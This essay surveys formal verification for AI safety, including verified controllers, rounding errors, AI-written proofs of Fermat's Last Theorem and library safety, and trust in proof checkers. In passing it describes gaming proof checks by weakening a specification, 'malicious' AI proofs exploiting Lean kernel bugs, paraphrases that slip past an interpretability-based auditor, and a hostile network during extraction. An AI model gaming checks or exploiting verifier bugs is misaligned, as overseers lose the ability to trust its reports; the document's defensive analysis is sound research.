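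The transformers in that study had a single layer and lacked some standard components. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) reached the scale of GPT-2 by changing the model. He studied the simple task of choosing a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. He replaced functions that solvers handle badly with simpler ones, and the attention heads involved with short programs. He also removed all 25 normalisation steps, which slightly reduced performance. The part of the model that does the task then had only three connections. In about a minute, a solver verified that it makes the right choice on 1,280 listed prompts, and still does so when the model's final internal state changes slightly.

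This is a proof about part of a large model, but it covers only one choice between two characters on a fixed list of prompts. Running the model on each prompt would have established most of the same result. A matching task with brackets, which seems to require the same algorithm, needed all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify", which agrees with Omohundro's view that designers should choose systems they can verify.

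Researchers usually explain an unmodified language model using a second network, trained to reproduce the model's internal state with a small number of features that people can label. A further weakness of these explanations is that they could mislead a safety auditor. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a request activates features about cultivating a pathogen, so the auditor blocks it. After a slight paraphrase, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

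They used verification tools to bound the difference between the two networks over a region that includes such paraphrases, working one layer at a time because the tools could not handle the whole of GPT-2. The gap was large and grew in later layers. Retraining the second network cut the proven bound in one layer by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived a paraphrase. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. A proof about an explanation applies to the model only if someone has bounded the gap between them, and for language models the known bounds are still too loose for an auditor to rely on.

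### Certificates for controllers

When a network controls a machine, researchers can prove properties much closer to safety than local robustness is. They usually do this by finding a certificate, a function of the machine's state that reduces a claim about the machine's whole future to a claim about one step.

A Lyapunov function proves that a machine will settle at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and gets smaller with every step. Suppose a vehicle is at position *a*, its target is at *b*, and its controller moves it half of the remaining distance at each step. The two-unit network from earlier computes |*a* − *b*|, the distance to the target. After one step the vehicle is at (*a* + *b*)/2, so the distance is |*a* − *b*|/2. Because the distance halves at every step, the vehicle approaches the target from any starting point.

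A barrier function certifies that a machine never enters a dangerous state. It defines a set of states that includes the starting state, excludes every dangerous one, and cannot be left in a single step. By induction, the machine stays in the set forever. The rule that an agent's recorded spending never exceeds 100 units works the same way.

Nobody can guess these functions for complicated machines, so researchers train a second network to act as one. A verifier then checks the one-step condition over a whole region of states, and any counterexamples it finds can guide further training. As with proof-carrying code, people need to trust only the check.

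VNN-COMP includes both types. One set of 80 problems concerns the stability of a simulated drone. The two leading tools solved all 80, and no other tool proved any. Another set requires a safety certificate to hold throughout a bounded space of states, not just near chosen examples. Three tools solved all 12 problems in that set, proving six and refuting six.

These systems are small, with states described by two to six numbers. The drone's movements also come from a network trained to approximate its physics, so the theorem applies to that approximation. In practice, a runtime monitor would have to detect when the real drone departs from it. VNN-COMP mostly tests networks in isolation. Sasaki (2026) reports on a sister competition, which had four tools in 2026, for verifying a controller and its machine as they interact over time.

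The method does not carry over to a chatbot, partly because of size and partly because a certificate requires a set of dangerous states and a rule for how the state changes. An altitude below zero is easy to specify as a dangerous state, but nobody has a comparable description of a user being deceived, or a formula for how people respond to what they read.

### Weights and rounding errors

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about", and that even a very small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. He also objected to proofs that treat a computer's numbers as real numbers, and called their conclusions "completely irrelevant".

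The results from 2026 support his point about size. No tool in VNN-COMP handled a network with even a billion parameters, and whole-model guarantees for transformers have been limited to much smaller networks than that. Memory is part of the problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools have to fit a network's weights and all its linear bounds on a single processor. They adapted two techniques that developers use to spread the training of large models over many processors. This allows larger networks, but it does not tighten the bounds or reduce the number of cases.

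Some properties hold by design for a network of any size, so "intractable" is too strong as a general claim. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example that token probabilities lie between 0 and 1. He argues that people don't care about properties like this, and that objection is harder to answer.

The objection about rounding is also partly right. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000. For *a* between 0 and 1, a unit that computes ReLU((*a* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000) in this format therefore always outputs 0, although in real arithmetic its output is *a*. A verifier that assumed real arithmetic could prove that the output is at least ½ whenever *a* is, which would be false on the machine for every such *a*.

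Rounding affects practical results too. One set of 50 problems in the 2026 competition concerned a car's cruise control. The winner proved 34 properties and refuted the other 16, while the runner-up refuted 17, so at least one property counted as both proved and refuted. Neither tool lost points for it. The rules permit this because rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is genuine. A tool gets full marks for a counterexample that misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, but it can't use that counterexample to overturn another tool's proof.

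One remedy is to include the rounding errors in the bounds. Each basic operation in 32-bit arithmetic has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, barring extremely large or small numbers. A verifier can add up the worst possible errors, and if the property still holds after allowing for them, it also holds on the machine. PyRAT, the tool in third place, keeps its bounds sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor. The remedy works less well for large language models, because they have many more layers in which errors can grow and often use shorter number formats. In one common 16-bit format, the relative error in a single operation can reach 0.4%.

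Another remedy is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations, instead of an idealised formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems for tools that do this, each a self-contained C program, ranging from a single activation function, such as a ReLU, to a complete network. This approach answers the objection directly, but verification is harder because the tool must account for every rounding step. Somani kept to exact fractions and checked separately that the running model agreed with them on his test prompts. That is reasonable for a fixed list of prompts, but not for a region with too many inputs to run.

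Proofs about neural networks therefore remain relevant despite rounding, as long as the verifier accounts for it. The size of frontier models is a much more serious obstacle, and is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro would rather have an AI write ordinary code and verify that.

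## Can AI write software together with its proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs far more proofs than people could write. The proof for the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years, and the Linux kernel is thousands of times larger than seL4. In 2023 they forecast that machine learning would automate this work. A year later, Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems as well as a PhD-level mathematician by 2026. If these forecasts had failed, the rest of the plan would have taken too much work to try.

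The forecasts about proving came true roughly on time. AI systems now write programs with proofs attached and prove properties of programs people wrote years ago. The plan also needs AI to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, and there is much less evidence that this can work.

### How a model works with a proof checker

In vericoding, a person writes a formal specification, and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Suppose the specification asks for a program that divides a whole number *n* ≥ 0 by a whole number *d* > 0. The program must return a quotient *q* and a remainder *r* such that *n* = *qd* + *r* and 0 ≤ *r* < *d*. A language model might propose this:

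1. Start with *q* = 0 and *r* = *n*.
2. While *r* > *d*, subtract *d* from *r* and add 1 to *q*.
3. Return *q* and *r*.

Along with the program, the AI supplies this invariant for the loop: *n* = *qd* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0. The verification tool checks that the invariant holds at the start, which it does because *n* = 0 × *d* + *n*. It also checks that each pass preserves the invariant, which follows from (*q* + 1)*d* + (*r* − *d*) = *qd* + *r*. The loop must end, because *r* gets smaller each time. But when the loop ends, the tool can conclude only that *r* ≤ *d*, and the specification requires *r* < *d*. The tool rejects the proof and reports the condition it could not establish.

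The model can now look for an input that breaks the program. If *n* = *d*, the loop never runs and the program returns a remainder of *d*. The model changes the second step to "while *r* ≥ *d*" and resubmits everything, and this time every condition holds.

The tool can also reject a correct program. If the model had written the correct loop but left *r* ≥ 0 out of the invariant, the tool would have rejected it because nothing would have ruled out a negative remainder. After each rejection, the model has to work out whether to repair the code or the proof, and on a large program it may have to do this thousands of times.

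Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model's hallucinations do little harm here, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model must try again. Even a model that often fails is therefore useful. If ordinary AI-written code is right 80% of the time, users have to find the wrong fifth themselves. A vericoding model that succeeds 80% of the time wastes some computation on failed attempts, but every program it delivers meets its specification. The model must not be able to edit the specification, since weakening it is the easiest way to get a proof accepted. A checked proof can also mislead in subtler ways.

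### From benchmark tasks to Fermat's Last Theorem

In his November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that when people supplied the program, language models' success rate at proving it correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When models were given only a specification, he reported success on 82% of tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

In Dafny, the model supplies hints, such as the loop invariant above, and an SMT solver finds the rest of the proof. In Lean, the model usually has to write out much more of the argument. The tasks also differed between languages, so the gap between 82% and 27% is partly due to differences in what the models had to prove.

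These scores are now mainly of historical interest. An AI prover called Aleph has since scored 99.4% on PutnamBench, a collection of formally stated problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. Benchmark tasks are also short, whereas real verification projects require thousands of connected results. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Anthropic's AI model Claude could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

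By September 2026 it needed much less management. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to check. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to write a proof in Lean, and planned for it to last several years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced a complete Lean proof in 11 days, largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

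A team of Claude agents shared the work. A platform called Prove2Me held a plan of the proof, whose milestones closely followed Wiles's argument. It also kept a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse earlier results. Tegmark and Omohundro had counted on dividing the work this way to keep the search for proofs manageable. Anthropic puts the agents' total output at about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 per line of Lean. A line of Lean rarely exceeds a few dozen tokens, so most of the output must have been planning and failed attempts.

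Nobody has to read the 13 million lines. The theorem's statement fits on one line, and a separate program confirmed that the statement Claude proved is the same as the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library.

People had already found a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude's task was to make it complete and formal. Verifying a program is a similar task if Omohundro is right that a competent programmer already knows roughly why the program works.

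### 123 libraries that do not crash

Attackers can use AI too, which gives software companies a new reason to want proofs. The verification company Runtime Verification recounts in *AI is making software harder to secure* how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a simple script to ask a model for exploits in code that people had reviewed for decades, and the model found 500 serious vulnerabilities. Finding and fixing bugs one at a time is a poor defence if attackers can find them just as easily.

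In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup, reported a different approach in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. People had written these libraries without verification in mind, so this was a harder test than the vericoding benchmark, where the model could choose code that was easy to prove.

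Every library was already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software with random and deliberately malformed inputs. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. If the program crashes, the test has found a bug. The developers who wrote these tests had therefore implicitly specified that the program should exit normally whatever bytes it receives.

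The researchers turned a test into a theorem by replacing "for every input we tried" with "for every input". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, failed assertion or memory-safety error (reading or writing memory it shouldn't). An input near that limit has over 500 million bits, so there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and fuzzing can test only a tiny fraction of them. Claude proved the property for 239 entry points, and the small checker inside Rocq accepted the proofs.

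The theorems are about the machine instructions the compiler produced, so they hold even if the compiler has bugs, and programmers can use any compiler. CompCert's users also avoid trusting an unverified compiler, but they have to compile their programs with CompCert.

The proofs are long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total. One program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the programmer Alperen Keles gives a much higher total for the project, a billion lines.

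Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because machine-written proofs tend to be wordy and "does not crash" is a much weaker property than the one the seL4 team proved. Even if the true figure were a hundred times smaller, no company would have paid people to do the work.

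Trying to prove a program correct is also a thorough way to search for bugs. Suppose a program writes to position *i* of a buffer with *k* places. The proof must show that *i* < *k* at that instruction. If Claude can't derive this from what the program has already checked, it can try to construct an input for which *i* ≥ *k*. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the theorem applies to the repaired version, so only people who install the repair benefit from it.

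Claude could not prove some of the targets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those targets, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes and the components that users have to trust. Outsiders can therefore check the published proofs and try to prove the remaining targets themselves.

The theorems prove little about whether the libraries work correctly. An image library that decoded every photograph as a grey square would still satisfy them unless the error made one of the library's own assertions fail. They also apply only to the 239 entry points, so a library may contain functions that no theorem covers. The model of the computer is simplified too. Each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor, an open design with a fairly simple instruction set. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading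 shared libraries when a program starts) and hardware malfunctions as risks that the proofs leave out.

Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, as Anthropic and Theorem acknowledged. A week later, the security company Zellic and its collaborator V12 published a proof about an x86 program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why this was harder than the RISC-V proof. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before the program's own code starts, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library in the RISC-V study. It also selects routines optimised for the processor. The text-comparison routine it selected takes 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, while the simpler library's routine on RISC-V takes 14.

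Leip's group started in mid-September 2026 and used frontier models guided by human experts. Their theorem covers every run of the program from launch to exit, including input, output and memory allocation. It assumes one specific processor, a cooperative operating system and no interference from other software, and it allows the program to crash during start-up. These conditions are narrow, but the team built both the x86 model and the proof in about six weeks.

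### Programs written to be proved

An AI that writes both the program and its proof can choose a design that makes the proof easier. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library in Lean for the common zlib format. Its main theorem is that decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x* for all data *x*, so compressing a file never loses data. Programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this equation, so the theorem alone does not show that compressed files are smaller or that other software can read them. A researcher who fuzzed lean-zip found a buffer overflow, but it was in the unverified software that runs Lean programs.

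In the Anthropic study, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format, which is closer to what users want from compression. The same study produced a new interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust, with a proof that it matches a formal description of how standard Python behaves. The proof removed the need to test whether the interpreter matches that description, but Python has no official formal description, so only tests could show whether this one was right. The researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed 99.95% of the time, which leaves about 850 disagreements, all of them known edge cases.

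Another agent wrote and verified a program that carries out all 47 basic RISC-V instructions. The work took under 30 minutes, with no human help once the agent had the requirements. The agent kept input and output in separate, unproved code because proof assistants handle pure calculation much better than interaction with the outside world.

An engineer at zkSecurity has gone further and dispensed with high-level languages. He has AI agents write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean. The idea comes from a 2013 paper, which he read about ten years ago and wanted to try, but he was put off by the work of writing the proofs by hand. Now that AI can do that work, older methods like this are practical again.

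The best specific promise to test is one Tegmark made about the messaging app Signal. In the 2025 talk, he said that his team was verifying Signal and that it would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app." The Beneficial AI Foundation, which works with his group, later launched the effort publicly as Signal Shot. But Google DeepMind published a major result first. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that agents called AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean and verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

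EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof is about 6.5 million lines long and covers a small test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. The proof does not cover all of Signal's cryptographic library or the app on a user's phone. Still, this is a stronger kind of result than the absence of crashes, because it concerns what the code is meant to do.

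### Scoring the forecasts

The table compares what Tegmark and Omohundro expected with the position in December 2026.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Machine learning will automate the proof that code meets its specification (2023) | Largely correct for well-specified programs, though experts still set up many projects |
| AI will prove theorems at PhD level by 2026 (2024) | Correct, and too cautious about scale |
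| In an optimistic scenario, a model released in 2025 soon replaces the world's insecure software with verified versions (2024) | Wrong on timing; verified replacements are still rare |
| Signal will be the first formally verified messaging app (2025) | Partly fulfilled, for the core protections of a test program |
| Most of the powerful systems people deploy will not be neural networks (2023) | No sign of it |

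The forecasts about mathematics held up better than those that depended on people adopting the results. The effort needed to prove things has fallen much faster than people have changed the software they run.

Easier proving has also changed which part of the work is hard. Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's coding tool, had a model formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but add that such a run does not yet establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand. He wants people to stop using the phrase and name the properties they have proved instead.

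### Getting code out of a trained network

All this work deals with tasks that people could already program. But nobody knows how to write a conventional program that translates poetry or recognises a face as well as a neural network does. For tasks like these, Tegmark and Omohundro want to train a network first and then extract what it has learned as code.

Michaud, Liao, Lad and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave the clearest demonstration of extraction in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained small recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store a memory of it in a few numbers called the hidden state. They then used a program called MIPS to take each network apart and try to write its algorithm in Python.

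To see how this works, suppose a network has learned to add two binary numbers. It reads one digit of each at a time, starting from the right, and outputs one digit of the sum. MIPS goes through these steps:

1. It simplifies the network's weights without changing what the network computes.
2. It runs the network on many inputs and records the hidden states. They fall into two tight clusters, which MIPS labels 0 and 1.
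3. It builds a table showing, for each label and pair of digits, the output and the next label. With two labels and four pairs of digits, the table has eight rows.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and writes them as a program.

The formulas show that the label is the carry from ordinary addition. For digits *a* and *b* and carry *c*, the output *s* is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and the new carry *c*′ is 1 when at least two are.

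A verifier can now prove that the program adds numbers of any length correctly, which would be very hard to prove about the network. In every row of the table, *a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*c*′, so by induction, after *k* digits, the output so far plus 2ᵏ times the carry equals the sum of the two numbers read so far. The network might fail on very long numbers, because small errors in its hidden state could build up until a 0 looks like a 1.

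The proof doesn't cover the network, and it doesn't need to, because after extraction people discard the network and run the program. A mistake in the extraction produces a program that fails its proof, which wastes only the effort. By contrast, when an auditor uses an explanation to judge a model that will stay in use, any gap between the explanation and the model is dangerous.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks by taking neural networks apart to recover their algorithms. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 by writing the code directly, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The tasks were simple exercises on short lists of bits and whole numbers, and the networks were tiny. Even so, MIPS failed on nearly half of them, often because the hidden states did not fall into neat clusters.

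Later work on larger models has been less ambitious. For instance, the part of GPT-2 that Somani verified only chose between two quotation marks. Nobody has extracted a program that people can specify and prove correct for a task as hard as translation or face recognition.

Researchers could always write a network out as a program, with one line for each multiplication, but that program would be no easier to verify than the network. Extraction helps only when the task the network has learned has a short description, as addition does. Much of what a language model learns may have no short description, because it consists of millions of separate facts and patterns that no simple rule generates.

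### Does a smarter network explain itself better?

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a system is, the larger the fraction of its knowledge it can turn into programs. Cats can't code at all, while people can convert a modest fraction of what they know. If this trend continues, a system close to superintelligence would be very good at analysing its own knowledge and exporting it as provably safe code. Because the system would write the program itself, nobody would have to dissect its weights.

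A comparison between cats and people is thin support for a trend. People are also a mixed example, because greater intelligence has given them more explicit knowledge without helping them see how their own perception works. A skilled chess player can explain a plan and program a computer to search for one, but a person who recognises friends instantly can't say how.

Even if the conjecture is true, the part of a network's knowledge that nobody can extract might still grow. If one system has 100 units of knowledge and can export 20% of it as verified code, 80 units remain in the network. If its successor has 1,000 units and can export 60%, 400 units remain. The successor produces 30 times as much verified code, which would be very valuable, but people who want everything it can do have a stronger reason than before to run the network itself.

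The conjecture also implies that extraction works best on the systems that are most dangerous to build. Developers have to train the near-superintelligent network and keep it under control while they extract what it has learned. If the network is hostile, the proof checker protects people from a program that breaks its specification, but not from anything else the network might do during extraction.

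The 2026 results show that AI can now produce and verify large amounts of explicit code, an ability that extraction requires. They do not test the conjecture, because people already knew how to program parsers, compression and cryptography. To test it, researchers could take a skill that only networks have, ask successive models for a verified program that performs it, and see whether the performance gap between the programs and the networks narrows.

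### Would people choose the verified version?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself, partly because it would be uncompetitive. He doesn't think explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He thinks people should use explicit software where it does perform better, but someone will still have to address the risks of the neural networks that do the remaining tasks.

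History supports his view. Programmers spent decades writing rules for translating text, transcribing speech and labelling photographs, and learned systems came to outperform those rules in all three tasks. The last row of the table of forecasts suggests that this trend has not reversed.

But verified code can compete with ordinary code. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca describes how the company Harmonic used its agent Aristotle on a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The agent fixed bugs and proved that a faster version gives the same results as the original. Programmers often avoid aggressive optimisations for fear of introducing errors, and a proof removes that fear. Competition may therefore favour proof in operating systems, cryptography and other software that people already write by hand, the same software an attacking AI would target.

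For the remaining tasks, Omohundro would still require a proof in any dangerous setting, but somebody would have to enforce that rule against firms with a better but unproven product. Checking only the network's actions, as the Airlock does, takes less work but leaves the network in place, as Hatfield-Dodds argues.

He also objects to the idea that people could keep powerful AI as a mere tool. In his view, "a trivial for-loop is the only difference between a tool and an agent." Once a tool exists, somebody will ask it which action would be best and tell it to answer with commands for a robot. A short program can then carry out the commands, report what happened and ask again.

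The objection applies to the model that writes vericoded programs, not to the programs themselves, since a verified division program run in a loop just divides repeatedly. Evidence from 2026 strengthens the objection, because people already run such models as agents. A team of agents produced the Fermat proof by working for 11 days with little supervision, in the kind of loop he describes. Anyone with access to such a model can ask it for actions instead of proofs.

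Tegmark wants people to stop assuming that they will deploy their most powerful networks, but a theorem about a program cannot prevent them from doing so. Tegmark and Omohundro's design adds a second safeguard: a robot built as provably compliant hardware would refuse commands that arrived without a proof. This would work only if such robots existed and people could not easily get ordinary ones.

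### Would AI's help come too late?

Andrew Dickson conceded in his 2024 critique that AI would probably get better at proving theorems. In his fourth challenge, he argued that the bottleneck is the work needed before anyone can prove that a system is safe in the world, which is modeling the relevant part of the world and specifying what counts as harm. He saw little evidence that AI would soon transform either task. Experts have already put millions of hours into physics and biology without producing the kind of models required. He argued that because an AGI is by definition about as capable as a human expert, adding many AGIs might not make a decisive difference. If only a superintelligence could do the work, the help would come after the danger had already arrived.

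The Fermat proof is evidence that AI agents can be decisive even if they are only as capable as human experts. Experts had planned to spend years on the proof, but a large group of fast agents that didn't need rest took 11 days. Enough workers of ordinary expert ability can change what is feasible, at least when the work divides into pieces and a computer can check each one.

AI has also begun to help with modelling, though only of digital systems. Leip's team had a working model of x86 programs within weeks. The startup SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's graphics processors, to prove that the programs running on them are correct. The library study automatically converted existing tests into specifications. None of this required superintelligence, and it covers much of what Omohundro meant when he said he was focused on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks.

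But engineers designed these systems and wrote manuals for them. If a model of x86 is wrong, a programmer can run an instruction on a real chip and compare the results in a fraction of a second. The human immune system has no manual, and an experiment on it can take months or years, no matter how many AI agents work on the problem. Even with a 13-million-line proof about whole numbers, Dickson's objection still holds for threats that pass through living bodies or human minds.

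## Can a proof written by an AI be trusted?

Under Omohundro's proposal, people don't need to read an AI's proofs as long as they can trust the proof checker, its axioms and the statement it has checked.

### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the proof

A formal proof is a list of lines. In the simplest systems, each line must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier lines by a single rule, which lets us conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B". If the proof names the earlier lines it uses, a checker only has to look them up and compare symbols. If the axioms are true and the rule never leads from true statements to a false one, then every line the checker accepts is true, by induction on the number of lines. This argument doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a valid proof from a hostile superintelligence is as trustworthy as one from a careful mathematician.

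Checking a proof also takes far less computation than finding one. This is true of the short Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, and checkers for richer languages are fast too. A new checker called con-leche can verify Lean's library Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect.

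The argument still depends on the checker, the axioms, the compiler and the processor, which make up the trusted base. The statement proved must also mean what people think it means, and this has been the hardest condition to meet.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving the number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it.

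The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel with this bug could be made to accept any theorem, including one about the safety of an AI. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

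The kernel had omitted a check on one complicated kind of definition. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Only code that bypassed Lean's usual front end, which does make the check, could reach the bug, so existing proofs were probably unaffected. Mathlib has since also passed con-leche, which has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction.

This is less reassuring for AI-written proofs, since an AI can write code that bypasses the front end. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the user. It puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs" in the malicious category and recommends checking them with a separate tool called comparator. But the Collatz bug could get past comparator too, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2*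 (2026).

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found very few bugs of this kind for years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Joachim Breitner, who developed con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. That is mildly encouraging, though a successful exploit might be hard to notice.

### Several checkers instead of one

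The standard defence is to recheck a proof with independently written kernels, which are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Yet Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, the main external checker for Lean, because it exploited a different bug in each program. Nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel had omitted, but the week-old version involved had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed.

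If two kernels each wrongly accepted one random bad proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. That figure doesn't hold against an adversary that looks for a bug in each kernel and builds one proof to exploit both. A second kernel still makes the attack harder, because both bugs have to be unpatched at the same time, but it helps less if the kernels have a common origin. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported that part of the code.

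Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, is sceptical of using independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published on 30 July, he wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. People had deliberately searched for those bugs, so they aren't quite the kind of case Paulson meant, but they show that a second checker can stop a real attack.

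Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursive data structures, and he understood the Collatz bug to be in those rules. Isabelle derives the same structures from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. He compares writing such derivations to breaking rocks. AI now does much of this work with little human effort, which strengthens the case for small kernels like the Metamath checker.

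Lean's developers are also working on simpler kernels, but their main response has been to verify the checker itself. Claude wrote the checker con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can accept a contradiction only if set theory contains one. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable because of Gödel's theorem on consistency. The verification is also partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. But a kernel bug would matter only if it affected that particular proof, which experts can examine at length.

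A verified checker can still go wrong if the software underneath it is faulty. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in Lean's low-level handling of text that made the editor mark a nonsensical proof a few lines long as correct. The kernel was not at fault. To guard against errors in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers. Running the check on different processors would catch most chance hardware faults, but not deliberate tampering with the machines.

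Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command runs them all. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it. But one of the largest developments has over 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current method of external checking does not scale to projects of that size.

### Four questions about an AI-written proof

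In November 2026 Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, listed four questions to ask before believing that an AI's Lean code proves a theorem:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Compiling the code is routine, but it can require a powerful computer. The blog's author ran out of memory when he tried to compile Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and would not comment on the proof until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, because a program written by an AI could in theory delete his files.

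Comparator can answer the third question. The user supplies the theorem's statement in a separate file, along with a list of permitted axioms (see Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index), so the AI can't substitute an easier theorem or assume what it was supposed to prove. An extra axiom is sometimes reasonable, such as when a proof relies on an older result that nobody has formalised. But Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, warned that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The additional kernels help answer the fourth question. Only the first question requires a person to judge what a sentence means.

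OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows how easily people skip that judgement. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Xena, people had still not systematically asked the four questions about the papers by 12 November, although its author had no reason to expect failures.

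Lean code accompanied 290 of the results, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, though a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did. The checking is still worth having, since the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

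### A valid proof of the wrong statement

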